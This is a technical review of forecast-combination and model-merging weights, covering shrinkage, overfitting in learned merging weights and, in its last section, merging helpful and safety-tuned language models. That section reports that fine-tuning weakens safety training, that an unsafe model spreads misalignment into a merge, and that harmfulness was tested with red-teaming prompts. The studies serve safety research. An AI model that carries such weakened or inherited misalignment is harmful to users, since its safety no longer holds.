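A simpler way to restrain the weights is to limit the values they can take. *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* (Zou, Vasnev and colleagues, 2025) compares the common limits. Making the weights sum to one keeps the combination unbiased if every forecast is unbiased. If the weights summed to 0.9, several perfect forecasts of 10 would combine to 9. The error would also rise and fall with the outcome, so successive errors would tend to be related. But weights that must sum to one can't correct forecasts that are all too high by the same proportion.

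Also requiring the weights to be nonnegative keeps the combination within the range of the individual forecasts. It prevents the large weights of opposite sign that regression often gives to highly correlated forecasts. However, the combination can no longer subtract one forecast's errors from another's.

Forecasts A and B from the earlier example, with error variances of 4 and 6 and a covariance of 4.5, show both effects. The best weights are 1.50 and −0.50, which give a variance of 3.75. If weights must be nonnegative, the best choice is A alone, with a variance of 4.00. But with 20 past periods, the typical error in the estimated weight is 0.43, almost as large as the negative weight.

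Zou and colleagues explain that, when the weights must sum to one, the nonnegativity limit is equivalent to shrinking the covariance matrix. In this example, it gives the same weights as lowering the covariance from 4.5 to 4 and B's variance from 6 to 5. The limit discounts the high covariance that led to the negative weight, which helps if that covariance is a fluke of the sample but hurts if it is real. Much can depend on this, since in Elliott and Liao's simulations estimated weights won only when the best weights could be negative.

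Ignoring the correlations altogether is a stronger restraint. The resulting inverse-variance weights can't be negative, but two near-copies of the same forecast each receive full weight, as if they were independent. A compromise by Soule and colleagues (2024) keeps a separate variance for each forecaster but assumes the same correlation between every pair. Ten forecasters then require 11 estimates instead of 55.

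### Trimming, and the average as a candidate

"Trimming" can refer to two things. A trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest of the current forecasts, whoever made them, and a winsorized mean replaces them with the nearest remaining values. Neither needs past data. Wang and colleagues cite Jose and Winkler (2008), who found both appealing when the forecasts vary widely. Both methods protect against typing errors and wild guesses, but not against a forecaster who is always mediocre.

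Dropping members with poor records keeps them from worsening the combination, but it requires data, and the right way to judge a member is unclear. A forecaster with large errors may still be useful if those errors offset everyone else's. The lasso can account for this, and in the European survey it sometimes selected the two worst forecasters, mostly after the 2008–09 recession. Yet averaging the lasso's top three gave an error of 1.45, compared with 1.41 for the three with the best individual records. The lasso's way of choosing is better in theory, but it relies on relationships among 23 forecasters estimated from 20 quarters of data.

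Qian and colleagues propose forming several combinations of the forecasts, including the simple average and some with estimated weights. They then weight these combinations using AFTER, which shifts weight toward whichever has been most accurate so far. The result moves toward the simple average if the estimated weights are too noisy, and can stay close to the estimated weights if they do well.

The extra loss from trying to match the best candidate grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so going from ten to eleven raises it by about 4%. But the method needs time to learn which candidate is best, and which one is best may change. It also can't achieve anything that none of the candidates achieves.

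### Using the current forecasts as well as the record

Shrinkage usually pulls the weights toward equality, but it can pull them toward any starting weights. Su, Guo and Zhang (2026), in *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts*, start from weights based on each expert's past accuracy, then adjust them when an expert's current forecast is far from the others. One version of their method minimizes

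Σ wᵢ²(μᵢ − μ̄)² + c · Σ(wᵢ − sᵢ)²,

with nonnegative weights that sum to one. Here μᵢ is expert i's current forecast, μ̄ is the center of the group, and sᵢ is the starting weight. The first term reduces the weight of outliers, and the second keeps the weights close to the past record. In the Bayesian reading, the second term represents a prior belief centered on the record instead of on equality.

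Suppose three experts predict growth of 1.9, 2.1 and 3.0, the center is 2.0, and the starting weights are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50. The third expert has the best record but is the outlier. That expert's weight falls from 0.50 to 0.47 with c = 10, to 0.30 with c = 1, and to 0.07 with c = 0.1.

Su and colleagues tested the method on forecasts of Walmart's product sales from the M5 competition, where every team had a complete record, and on the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, where forecasters join and leave. In both, it beat methods that used only past accuracy or only current forecasts, as well as a machine-learning benchmark. It performed consistently well when past accuracy and current forecasts had a similar influence on the weights, and it tended to rely more on past accuracy as the number of experts grew.

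Su and colleagues also prove that, as the number of experts increases, the method's error falls at the same rate as that of the simple average. This suggests that the method does no serious harm in a large group, but it doesn't show that the method is better than the simple average. The proof assumes that the experts' forecasts are independent draws with the same mean. When one expert knows something the others don't, the first term reduces that expert's weight when it should increase. The only COVID-19 model to predict the surge in cases in July 2021 would have lost weight for this reason, although its good record would have offset some of the loss.

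### When members differ greatly in quality

Shrinking the weights toward equality is harmful when one member is much better than the others. Suppose two forecasts have uncorrelated errors with variances of 1 and 9. The best weight on the first is 0.90, which gives a variance of 0.90, while the simple average has a variance of 2.50. With 20 past periods, estimating the weight adds only about 0.045 to the variance, so the best λ (the fraction of the way to equal weights) is about 0.03. A forecaster who shrinks halfway by default gets a variance of 1.31, compared with 0.945 without shrinkage. Any λ above about 0.21 makes the combination worse than the first forecast alone.

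Most of the evidence for strong shrinkage comes from groups whose members were fairly similar in accuracy. In the European survey, the worst forecaster's root mean squared error was only 24% higher than the best forecaster's. Among the 23 methods that Blanc took from the M3 competition, the average error variances ranged from 6% below to 29% above that of a standard benchmark. These results provide little evidence about a group with one expert and several novices.

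Equal weights are a safer target for shrinkage once the weak models have been screened out, but Qian and colleagues warn that screening can be as difficult as choosing or weighting the models. If the differences between models are large and well established, shrinking toward weights that reflect them is better. This may apply to the language models trained for coding, safety and general feedback when they are tested on coding. Strongly unequal weights scored about twice as high on those tests as nearly equal ones, so heavy shrinkage toward equal weights could have lost much of the gain.

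## Do learned merging weights overfit on data like the tuning data?

Engineers who merge models had to choose between equal and learned weights from the start. In 2022, Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned one starting model many times with different training settings and merged the results into "model soups". *Souper-Model* (Maiti, Budhiraja and colleagues, 2025) describes three recipes from that work. A uniform soup gives every model the same weight, and a learned soup uses weights set by gradient descent. A greedy soup is made by adding models one at a time, from best to worst, and keeping those that help, so data determines which models are included but not their weights, which are equal. The greedy soups looked the most promising. Diebold and Shin similarly found that choosing a few European forecasters and averaging their forecasts worked best.

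Those models had all learned the same task. Models that have learned different tasks differ more in what they can do, so good weights can produce a larger gain. By the break-even rule, a larger gain can offset more estimation error.

### One hundred examples and up to 196 weights

*Model Merging is Secretly Certifiable* has the most direct measurements of the generalization gap. The researchers started with eight versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, each fine-tuned for a different image-classification task. For each task, they merged the seven versions fine-tuned for the other tasks and fitted only the merging weights, using 100 labeled images from the left-out task. They then measured the merged model's error on that task's full test set.

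The four methods fit very different numbers of weights. Task arithmetic fits one weight shared by all the models. TIES-merging also fits one weight, but first drops small parameter changes and resolves sign conflicts between the models. The other two methods are versions of AdaMerging. One fits a weight for each model, and the other fits a weight for each model in each of 28 layers. The table gives average errors over five tasks.

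| Method | Weights fitted | Error on tuning data | Error on test data | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without merging | 0 | 56.2% | 59.6% | 3 |
| Task arithmetic | 1 | 46.7% | 49.2% | 3 |
| TIES-merging | 1 | 43.8% | 47.0% | 3 |
| AdaMerging, one weight per model | 7 | 37.7% | 40.7% | 3 |
| AdaMerging, layer by layer | 196 | 21.7% | 35.9% | 14 |

The original CLIP has no fitted merging weights to overfit, but it also scored three points higher on the tuning images than on the test set, so the tuning images were evidently a little easier. The three-point gaps for the methods with one or seven weights are therefore not a sign of overfitting. With 196 weights, about 11 points of the gap come from the fitting.

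That is a lot of overfitting, but on average it was not harmful. The layer-by-layer weights had a test error 13 points lower than task arithmetic, which weights the models equally. On photographs of house numbers, for example, they cut the error from 58.9% to 28.8%. The possible gain from tuning the weights was large enough to outweigh the noise, even with more weights than examples.

Textures were an exception. The layer-by-layer weights fitted the tuning images slightly better than task arithmetic (34.0% error against 35.4%) but did worse on the test images (56.5% against 49.9%), which is harmful overfitting. The seven-weight version also did badly on the test images (56.9%), but for a different reason. Its error was 44.2% even on the tuning images, although its seven weights could have been set equal, as in task arithmetic, so the problem was in the search or in what it was minimizing.

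The averages leave out three tasks on which merging barely improved on the original CLIP, namely recognizing car models, aerial scenes and everyday scenes. The researchers excluded these failures because they wanted to certify successful learning, but the failures matter for a study of overfitting. On cars, the test error rose from 40.1% without merging to 40.9% with one weight, 41.8% with seven and 43.0% with 196, even though the 196 weights fitted the tuning images best. Over all eight tasks, the layer-by-layer weights lead task arithmetic by 8 points rather than 13. Overfitting did harm on two of the eight, cars and textures, where these weights did worse than equal weights and failed to improve meaningfully on the original CLIP.

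The researchers also merged three fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B, a language model, using one common weight and 100 examples from each of a set of reasoning tasks. On the 15 tasks where this helped, the average test error fell from 75% to 53%, and the gap was again about three points. Part of the improvement probably has little to do with reasoning. Mistral-7B had an error of 100% on formal fallacies, where only two answers are possible, so it was probably not answering in the required format.

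### A guarantee that works like shrinkage

The main aim of *Model Merging is Secretly Certifiable* was a guarantee about new data that needs no separate test set. Its simplest form states that, with 95% confidence, the expected error on new data of the same kind is at most

tuning error + √[(KL + ln(n/δ)) / (2(n − 1))].

Here n = 100 is the number of tuning examples, and δ = 0.05 is the allowed chance that the guarantee fails. KL is the divergence between two normal distributions over the weights. The first, the prior, is fixed in advance and centers on equal weights, and the second centers on the learned weights. Both have a variance of 0.05 for each weight, so with seven models the divergence is 10 · Σ(wᵢ − 1/7)². Strictly, the guarantee covers a merged model that redraws its weights from the second distribution for every prediction.

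The bound penalizes the sum of squared distances from equal weights, as egalitarian ridge regression does, but inside a square root. Choosing weights to minimize the whole bound is thus a kind of shrinkage whose strength comes from theory instead of trial and error. The square root is about 0.20 if the weights stay equal and about 0.30 if their squared distances from equality add up to 1. Moving the weights that far therefore lowers the bound only if it cuts the tuning error by more than about ten percentage points. For the same total, each weight can move by 0.38 if there are seven weights, but by only 0.07 if there are 196.

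Seven weights did about as well under this restraint as without it, with an average test error of 40.9%. The restraint was far too strict for the layer-by-layer weights, whose average test error rose from 35.9% to 52.5%, worse than task arithmetic. Their generalization gap almost vanished, to about two points, because they could no longer fit even the tuning data. The search method may have caused some of the increase in test error. The researchers minimized the bound by evolutionary search because a count of errors provides no useful gradient, but evolutionary search has difficulty with 196 weights.

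The researchers brought the average test error back to 37.5% by centering the prior on better weights. They fitted these weights on half of the examples and minimized the bound on the other half. Forecasters likewise do better when they shrink toward unequal weights if the forecasts they combine differ greatly in quality.

Even so, the unrestrained weights had the lowest average test error. Restraining the weights improved the guarantee, meaning the upper bound on error. Without restraint, the bound for the layer-by-layer weights was 100%, which guarantees nothing. With the learned prior, the bound averaged 60%, still far above the actual error. A weak guarantee is therefore poor evidence of harmful overfitting, since the method with no useful guarantee performed best. Guarantees tighten with more data. With a few thousand examples and one weight per model, the bound came within five percentage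 points of the tuning error on all five tasks.

### How much data the weights can use

A developer who has examples for tuning the merging weights could also use them to train the merged model a little further. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared these two uses of the same data in *A Broader Look at Model Merging*. They merged specialists in nine image tasks for each of three CLIP models, and specialists in four language tasks, including medical diagnosis and sorting bank customers' questions, for each of four small language models. For tuning, they held out 10% of the training images and a total of 361 language examples.

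The table shows average test scores for plain weighted sums of the specialists' parameter changes. "Equal weights" is the better of two standard choices, either a weight of 1 for every specialist or equal weights that sum to one. The next two columns show scores with one tuned weight shared by all specialists and then with a separately tuned weight for each.

| Starting model | Equal weights | Tuned common weight | Tuned separate weights | Further training |
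|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 62.9 | 62.4 | 65.1 | 80.5 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 67.6 | 68.1 | 70.2 | 83.8 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 74.6 | 76.7 | 79.6 | 85.9 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 60.1 | 63.6 | 70.2 | 69.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 64.6 | 73.7 | 80.5 | 81.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.5 | 80.0 | 81.1 | 83.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 74.9 | 76.2 | 77.2 | 80.8 |

Separate weights beat equal ones for all seven models, both in the original test and when Yang and colleagues first dropped a random half of each specialist's parameter changes, a method called DARE. Estimated weights do much worse than this in most forecasting studies. But part of the gain comes from the common weight, a single number that sets how far the merged model moves from its starting point and does not favor any specialist over another.

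Yang and colleagues also tried up to three search methods for the separate weights and reported whichever had the best test score. For Qwen3-1.7B, Bayesian optimization, which uses earlier results to decide which weights to try next, reached 80.5. The alternative search reached 73.3, slightly below the common weight. The advantage of separate weights is therefore real in most rows of the table but probably smaller than reported.

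Tuning did occasionally hurt. TSV-M, another merging method, has a single weight, and tuning it for Qwen3-4B lowered the score from 81.3 to 79.7. A loss of this size is unsurprising with 361 tuning examples, only 25 of which came from one of the four tasks.

Yang and colleagues then varied the amount of tuning data for the image tasks. The next table gives the average test accuracy for CLIP ViT-B/32 at each limit on the number of tuning images per class.

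| Images per class | One common weight | Nine weights | All parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.4% | 62.9% | 68.4% |
| 2 | 62.1% | 64.3% | 72.3% |
| 4 | 62.3% | 64.4% | 75.2% |
| 16 | 62.1% | 64.7% | 77.9% |
| 64 | 62.4% | 64.7% | 79.3% |
| All available | 62.4% | 65.1% | 80.5% |

The nine tasks have 856 classes in total, so even the top row, with one image per class, uses 856 images to fit nine weights. These weights did about as well as a common weight. For CLIP ViT-B/16 they did slightly worse, at 67.8% against 68.1%, a difference well within the variation between random samples. With two images per class, they did better than the common weight for both models, and using all the remaining data added less than one point.

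Gains that level off this early mean that little estimation error remains. The merged model's accuracy is limited because nine weights can produce only a narrow range of models. When Yang and colleagues trained the merged CLIP further, its accuracy rose by 17.7 points. They split the resulting parameter change into the part that some choice of weights could have produced and the remainder. The remainder was 11 times as large, and the first part alone lowered the accuracy by 0.04 points. Adding one direction, taken from the gradient, to the search and trying random settings raised the accuracy from 65.1% to 68.8%.

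Further training also overfits when data are very scarce. Yang and colleagues merged two specialists, in satellite images and traffic signs, whose tasks have only 53 classes in total. With few images per class, training all the parameters fitted the tuning images perfectly but did worse on the test images than tuning a common weight. With more images, it did better than the common weight. Penalizing the squared distance from the merged model improved results when images were scarce and made them slightly worse when images were plentiful, as shrinkage does in forecasting.

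The nine-task experiment had shown no such reversal, perhaps because it had more varied tasks or because it had more data. To find out which, Yang and colleagues cut the nine tasks to about as many classes as the two-task experiments had. Training the parameters then did about as well as tuning the weights, and sometimes worse, so the amount of data mattered more than the number of tasks.

For the language models, Yang and colleagues had only 361 examples. Their main results come from training LoRA matrices, small additions to the network with far fewer adjustable numbers, because this usually scored higher than training all the parameters. Even so, the separate weights did slightly better for Qwen3-0.6B in the main comparison.

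### Splitting the loss into bias and variance

Yang and colleagues also measured how much of the loss comes from noise in the tuning data. They merged CLIP models specialized in satellite images and handwritten digits, and drew 20 tuning sets of each size. They fitted seven methods to each set: a single common weight, separate weights for each model or layer, LoRA matrices of three sizes, and all the parameters.

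For each test image, a method gives 20 sets of probabilities, one from each tuning set. Averaging their logarithms and rescaling gives a central prediction. This is the same product rule that output mixing uses, with equal weights on the 20 fitted models. Bias is the log loss of the central prediction, and variance is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the central prediction to the 20 individual ones. Their sum is exactly the expected log loss.

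Suppose there are two possible answers, and models from two tuning sets give the correct one probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5.

1. The product rule gives √(0.9 × 0.5) = 0.671 for the correct answer and √(0.1 × 0.5) = 0.224 for the other. These sum to 0.894, so the central prediction for the correct answer is 0.671/0.894 = 0.75.
2. The bias is −ln 0.75 = 0.288.
3. The average log loss of the two models is (−ln 0.9 − ln 0.5)/2 = 0.399, so the variance is 0.399 − 0.288 = 0.111.

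If both models had given the correct answer a probability of 0.75, the bias would be the same but the variance would be zero.

With few tuning images, the merging weights had a lower total loss than the methods that adjusted parameters, because their much lower variance outweighed their greater bias. With many images, the methods that adjusted parameters had the lower loss. A second pair of tasks, satellite images and traffic signs, showed the same pattern, but the best number of adjustable quantities was different.

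In forecasting, estimated weights are more flexible than a simple average. Developers who merge models have a third option, further training, which is far more flexible than either. Depending on how much data the developer has, learned merging weights can therefore beat equal weights because they are more flexible, and beat further training because they are less so.

Yang and colleagues also tried AdaMerging's original objective, which needs no labels, on 1,000 test images per task. With one weight for each specialist, CLIP ViT-B/32 scored 62.2%, just below the 62.9% for equal weights, probably because this objective rewards confident predictions, even wrong ones. Using separate weights for each layer raised the score to 75.7%. Since the tuning images came from the test set, these scores don't show how well the weights would do on new images.

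### Choosing the members before weighting them

Maiti and colleagues, most of them at Meta, developed Soup of Category Experts, a method that chooses which models to merge before tuning their merging weights. It looks for benchmark categories in which different models do well. On a leaderboard for function calling, where a language model has to write correct commands for other software, scores for different kinds of multi-turn conversation had correlations of 0.96 to 0.98 across models, so a model that was good at one kind was nearly always good at the others. But scores for basic multi-turn conversations and for requests collected from real users had a correlation of only 0.07.

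The method picks the best model for each weakly correlated category and drops the rest. It then tries equal weights and every set of weights from 0.1 to 0.9, in steps of 0.1, that sums to one. It keeps the set with the highest total score.

| Benchmark | Best single model | Average of all | Average of selected models | Tuned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling, 70B models | 78.6% | 68.3% | 78.4% | 80.7% |
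| Function calling, 8B models | 72.4% | 69.8% | 74.0% | 76.5% |
| Math in several languages, 7B models | 50.9% | 47.0% | 47.8% | 51.7% |
| Long documents, 70B models | 27.4% | 27.4% | 27.9% | 28.0% |

For function calling with 70-billion-parameter models, the tuned combination beat the average of all four models by 12.4 points. Selecting models accounts for 10.1 of those points and weighting them for 2.3. The method kept three models, including CoALM, which had the lowest overall score at 54.5%, and dropped one that had scored 62.3%. The lasso sometimes made similar choices among European forecasters.

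On the math benchmark, tuning the weights added 3.9 points, while selection added 0.8. One of the four candidates scored 50.9% and the others between 35.5% and 41.9%, so equal weighting gave the weaker models too much influence. Tuning added only 0.15 points for the long-document models, which had trained on variations of the same data and differed by less than three points. This agrees with forecasting theory, in which weights matter little when the members are about equally good.

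A serious limitation of all these scores is that they were measured on the tuning data. Maiti and colleagues describe no separate data for choosing the weights, and their procedure picks the weights that maximize performance on the benchmark's own categories. They also used leaderboard scores to select the models for function calling and math, assuming that future users would have a separate development set.

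With three models, the search compares 36 unequal settings with equal weights, so the best setting may win partly by luck. Suppose all 37 settings are equally good, the benchmark has 2,000 questions, and for any two settings, one is right and the other wrong on 10% of the questions. The best setting would then beat equal weights by about one point through luck alone, though the exact figure depends on the benchmark. Luck could therefore explain a good part of the 2.3 points for function calling and all of the 0.8 points by which the math combination beat its best member. It is unlikely to explain the 3.9 points that tuning added on math, or the 10.1 points from selection, which chose among only a few subsets.

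Maiti and colleagues checked for overfitting by running their 8B function-calling combination on three unrelated benchmarks, covering common sense, instruction following and difficult reasoning. It scored within about one point of its best member on each. This shows that the combination had not lost other abilities, but checking whether its function-calling score was inflated would require new function-calling questions.

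Another result suggests that the merged models combine their members' abilities. The 70B combination solved 32 of the 380 function-calling tasks that all three members had failed, which is combining for improvement in Qian and colleagues' terms. Some of the 32 may be lucky successes, since the search favored weights that happened to get more of these same tasks right.

### Searching with twenty examples

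An evolutionary search normally scores every candidate merge on every question in the tuning data. *MERGE³* (Mencattini, Minut and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a 1,000-trial search by Akiba and colleagues would take more than a month on a single consumer graphics card. It reduces the computation needed for scoring by a factor of 50, mainly by using as few as 20 questions.

A score on twenty questions is very noisy. A model that gets half of all questions right will typically score anywhere from 39% to 61% on a random 20. A search with 25 candidates in each of seven rounds scores up to 175 candidates. If they all had that same 50% accuracy and their scores were independent, the best would score around 80%. Real candidates answer the same questions and resemble one another, so their scores differ less by chance, but the search can still pick a candidate that was merely lucky.

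To reduce the noise, Mencattini and colleagues used item response theory, a method for scoring exams. It estimates the probability that a model answers a question correctly as

1 / (1 + exp(b − a·g)).

Here g is a list of 15 numbers describing the model's abilities, a describes how much the question relies on each ability, and b is the question's difficulty. The researchers estimated a and b from the public results of many other models, and g for each parent model from its answers to the full set of questions. They assumed that a merged model's abilities are a weighted sum of its parents' abilities, so they needed the candidate's 20 answers only to estimate the weights in that sum. The final score combines those 20 answers with predicted answers to all the other questions.

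This restrains the search by pulling the scores, instead of the weights, toward the values predicted from the parents' abilities. A candidate that gets several hard questions right by luck therefore gains less from them.

Mencattini and colleagues used the method to merge a Mistral-7B model specialized in mathematics with models specialized in other languages. For most languages, they scored candidate merges on 20 translated school math problems and tested the best ones on the remaining problems. The merged models were 10% to 20% more accurate than either parent, whereas standard merging methods often did worse than the parents. For Japanese, they scored candidates on up to 100 problems, but their merged model was still less accurate than one from Akiba and colleagues, who scored candidates on a full dataset.

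A separate experiment merged models for four languages, using 20 science questions in each.

| Language | Model for that language | Merged model |
|---|---|---|
| Italian | 61% | 69% |
| English | 75% | 79% |
| German | 61% | 72% |
| Dutch | 50% | 69% |

These tests used questions outside the scoring set, so they are much better evidence than a score on the tuning data. But the separation was incomplete, because the parents' abilities were estimated from their answers to the full dataset, including the test questions. This leak is probably small, since the search never used a merged model's answers to those questions, but it makes 20 examples look slightly more adequate than they were.

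Mencattini and colleagues also prove that if every candidate's score on the small set is within ε of its full score, the best small-set score is within ε of the best possible full score. The guarantee is weaker for the model that the search selects. Its full score can be ε lower than its small-set score, and the best candidate's small-set score can be ε lower than its full score, so the selected model can fall short of the best by up to 2ε. With 20 raw answers, ε could easily exceed 10 points, so the predicted answers and the large gains available explain the good results better than this theorem does.

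Larger scoring sets allow a comparison between searches with few and many weights. *Model Merging to Evolution* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods on ten specialists made from Gemma 2, a language model with about two billion parameters. Each method tuned on 200 examples per dataset and was tested on separate questions. LoraHub uses evolutionary search to find one weight per specialist. Evolutionary Model Merge (Akiba and colleagues) searches for separate weights in each layer and can also change the order of the layers.

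Over ten of the datasets, LoraHub averaged 40.1, Evolutionary Model Merge 38.1, and a simple rule that weighted each specialist by its validation score 36.2. When the methods had to handle two related datasets at once, the averages were 42.1, 41.9 and 40.3. (The ten-dataset averages omit two benchmarks for which the paper lists identical scores for several methods, apparently by mistake.) Searching for weights helped on new questions, but layer-by-layer weights brought no further benefit, whereas in the CLIP results they were clearly best on average. The layer-by-layer weights may have overfitted the 200 examples, or the evolutionary search may have failed to find good settings among so many. Scores on the tuning data would help show which happened, but Wang, Guo and colleagues report only test scores.

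### How flat the score is near the best weights

In forecasting, small errors in the weights do little harm because the loss is flat near the best ones. *Model Merging is Secretly Certifiable* provides evidence on whether the same is true of merging, because its guarantee requires random changes to the weights. For the version with seven weights, it shifted every weight at random with a standard deviation of 0.22, which is more than the 0.14 each model would get in a simple average. Across ten such draws, the error on the 100 images had a standard deviation of only 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points, depending on the task. The random shifts therefore did about equally well, but this doesn't show how much they increased the error compared with the learned weights.

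They also raised the standard deviation of the shifts for the layer-by-layer weights from 0.16 to 0.45 under the strict restraint, which increased the average test error over all eight tasks from 48.1% to 49.8%. The change also loosened the pull toward equal weights, which may have offset some of the increase in error. Many of the shifts presumably cancel out across the 196 weights as well.

Comparing different tuning samples leads to the same conclusion. When Yang and colleagues fitted nine weights to three random samples with two or more images per class, the standard deviation of CLIP ViT-B/32's test accuracy was at most about 0.6 points, so any differences between the fitted weights had little effect on accuracy.

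When performance is nearly flat around the best weights, hundreds of candidates may be almost equally good, so which one wins the search is largely a matter of luck. The winner's score on the tuning data will be too high, but the model will be nearly as good as the best one. Overfitting can therefore make a developer greatly overestimate a merged model's performance without leading them to choose a bad model.

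Weights only need to be roughly right, but the flat region has limits, and equal weights may lie outside it. For Qwen3-1.7B, equal weights scored 16 points below the best separate weights. On the math benchmark, Maiti and colleagues found that giving a weak model a weight of 0.9 and two others 0.05 each gave an average score of 37.0%, compared with 51.7% for the tuned combination.

The average score over tasks can also stay the same as the merging weights change, even when the scores on individual tasks do not. For example, moving weight from one specialist to another might raise one score by five points and lower another by five. Such a change could matter a great deal for a model that combines helpfulness with harmlessness.

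## Do weights tuned for a value trade-off hold on new prompts and tests?

A developer who combines a helpful model with a harmless one wants the result to stay safe on prompts that nobody tried during tuning. More questions from the same benchmark can't show whether it will. A test that could show this has four steps:

1. Choose the weights on one set of prompts with one scorer, such as a reward model, a safety classifier or a language model acting as judge.
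2. Compare the tuned weights with equal ones on new prompts of the same kind. A loss here is harmful overfitting.
3. Repeat the comparison on prompts from other sources, and then with a different scorer. A loss that appears only at this step comes from distribution shift.
4. Find the weights that would have been best on the new data, to see how far the best weights moved.

For two models, the fourth step largely explains the third. A score usually falls with the square of the distance from the best weight, so tuned weights beat equal ones if they are closer to the new best weight. Suppose tuning gives one model a weight of 0.80. This beats the equal weight of 0.50 only if the new best weight is above 0.65, the midpoint between the two.

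Several teams have tuned or varied the weight on a safety model, but none of them tuned weights on one set of prompts and then compared them with equal weights using different prompts and a different scorer. Each of their studies covers part of this test.

### Searching for a safety weight

In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) trained two copies of Aya 23, a multilingual language model with 8 billion parameters, one on general instructions and the other on safety examples, then merged them. They tried merging weights of 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1. For comparison, they trained a single model on a mixture with 15% safety data.

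GPT-4 evaluated responses in six languages. It labeled responses to red-teaming prompts, written to provoke harmful answers, as harmful or not, and compared responses to 200 general prompts with those of the original model. The team ran the whole comparison after fine-tuning on example responses and again after further training on pairs of better and worse responses. The table shows the reduction in harmful responses and the win rate on general prompts, both relative to the original model.

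| Model | Less harm, after examples | Win rate, after examples | Less harm, after pairs | Win rate, after pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General data only | 41.4% | 70.0% | 39.2% | 70.7% |
| Safety data only | 64.4% | 64.8% | 68.2% | 75.0% |
| Mixed data | 56.6% | 67.4% | 54.7% | 71.0% |
| Weighted sum | 49.1% | 76.0% | 48.6% | 75.0% |
| SLERP merge | 58.2% | 72.6% | 57.8% | 78.0% |
| TIES merge | 45.2% | 74.9% | 65.1% | 63.6% |

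SLERP, which moves from one model's parameters to the other's along an arc instead of a straight line, beat the mixed-data model on both measures at both stages. TIES-merging was much less consistent. Among the merges in the table, it reduced harm least at the first stage and most at the second, while its win rate fell from 7.5 points above the mixed-data model's to 7.4 points below. The original model, the languages and the judge were the same at both stages, so a merging method that works well at one stage of training can work poorly at the next.

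The second stage also had no real trade-off between the two measures. The safety model beat the general model on both, and it matched the weighted sum's win rate while reducing harm much more. A developer who assumed a trade-off and set equal weights would have given up safety without improving the win rate.

In a separate sweep, the team varied the safety model's weight in the weighted sum. Increasing the weight reduced harm but lowered general performance. A weight of 0.3 was enough to reduce harm more than mixed data did, but both weighted sums in the table reduced harm less than mixed data did. These results are hard to reconcile unless they come from different weights or different versions of the models.

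Aakanksha and colleagues do not mention using separate prompts to choose the weights. If the five weight settings were equally good and their scores independent, picking the best would inflate a 75% win rate by about 3.5 points, counting each prompt and its translations as one observation. The settings were tested on the same prompts, so the real inflation is probably smaller, and luck is unlikely to explain the weighted sum's gain of 8.6 points at the first stage. The safety test is a bigger concern because the team generated the safety training data from prompts in the same red-teaming dataset as the test prompts. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the merged model would handle unfamiliar attacks.

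The averages also hide differences between languages. After the second stage, the weighted sum scored about 25% worse on safety in English than the mixed-data model.

Equal weights are also risky when one of the models is unsafe. Aakanksha and colleagues cite *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (Hammoud and colleagues, 2024) for the finding that misalignment easily passes into a merged model.

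### Weights computed without prompts

One way to avoid fitting the weights to particular prompts is to calculate them from the models' parameters. In another paper called *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) compared 12 merging methods and three ways of mixing data for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They also proposed their own merging method, RESM.

In each layer, RESM adds up a model's unusually large parameter changes, those more than three standard deviations above the average size for their row. The model's weight in that layer is its share of the total across all the models. The calculation uses no prompts or scorer, so the weights can't overfit to either. However, a large change isn't necessarily a useful one, so a model can get a high weight without having become more harmless.

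Yang, Jin and colleagues report that their method, RESM, gains 1% to 3% over earlier merging methods and 2% to 5% over mixing data. RESM also adjusts how much detail it keeps from each layer, so the weights alone may not account for these gains. The team found that noise from the individual models accumulated as the number merged rose from 3 to 6, 9 and then 12. In forecasting, too, good weights are harder to find when more forecasts are combined.

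### Reusing a weight on new tasks

Fine-tuning an aligned model on harmless material, such as math problems, can weaken its safety training. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, repair this damage by merging the fine-tuned model with a second copy trained on safe responses. They merge only some layers. For each layer, they compare the fine-tuning change with its projection onto the difference between the aligned model and its unaligned predecessor. If the cosine similarity of the two, which measures how closely their directions agree, is below a threshold, the layer's new change is

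α · (fine-tuning change) + (1 − α) · (safety change).

For Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on math, merging cut harmful responses on DirectHarm, a set of dangerous requests, from 28.3% to 8.8%. Math accuracy was 78.5%, compared with 78.2% before.

The best results came with 0.6 to 0.9 of the weight on the fine-tuned model. Djuhera and colleagues used 0.8 for the two Llama models and 0.7 for Qwen-2 when they searched for the best thresholds. Equal weights lie just outside this range and would favor safety over accuracy. Averaged over all trainable layers, the safety model's weight was only about 0.09 in Llama-2 and 0.18 in Qwen-2, because the method merged 28 of 64 layers in Llama-2 and 34 of 56 in Qwen-2 and left the rest unchanged.

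RESTA, an earlier method with the same purpose, uses quite different weights. It trains a deliberately harmful model and subtracts a multiple of that model's changes from the fine-tuned one. Djuhera and colleagues tried multiples from 0.1 to 0.5 and found 0.5 best, which gives weights of 1 and −0.5. These sum to 0.5, whereas the best weights for SafeMERGE sum to 1. Because 0.5 was the largest multiple they tried, a larger one might have done better. A "safety weight" of 0.5 means different things in different methods, so a developer who changes methods has to choose the weight again.

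Djuhera and colleagues acknowledge that DirectHarm and HEx-PHI, the two safety tests they used, have no separate portion for tuning, so researchers routinely tune on the test itself, including in all the earlier work they compare against. For Llama-3.1 and math, they also tuned on 20% of the data and tested on the remaining 80%. The best threshold was about 0.70, close to the 0.75 they had found on the full data, and the held-out scores were statistically consistent with the main results. This is the second step of the ideal test, for one model and one task. They report the result for the threshold but not for the merging weight, and they conclude more broadly that searching on the full data does not cause overfitting.

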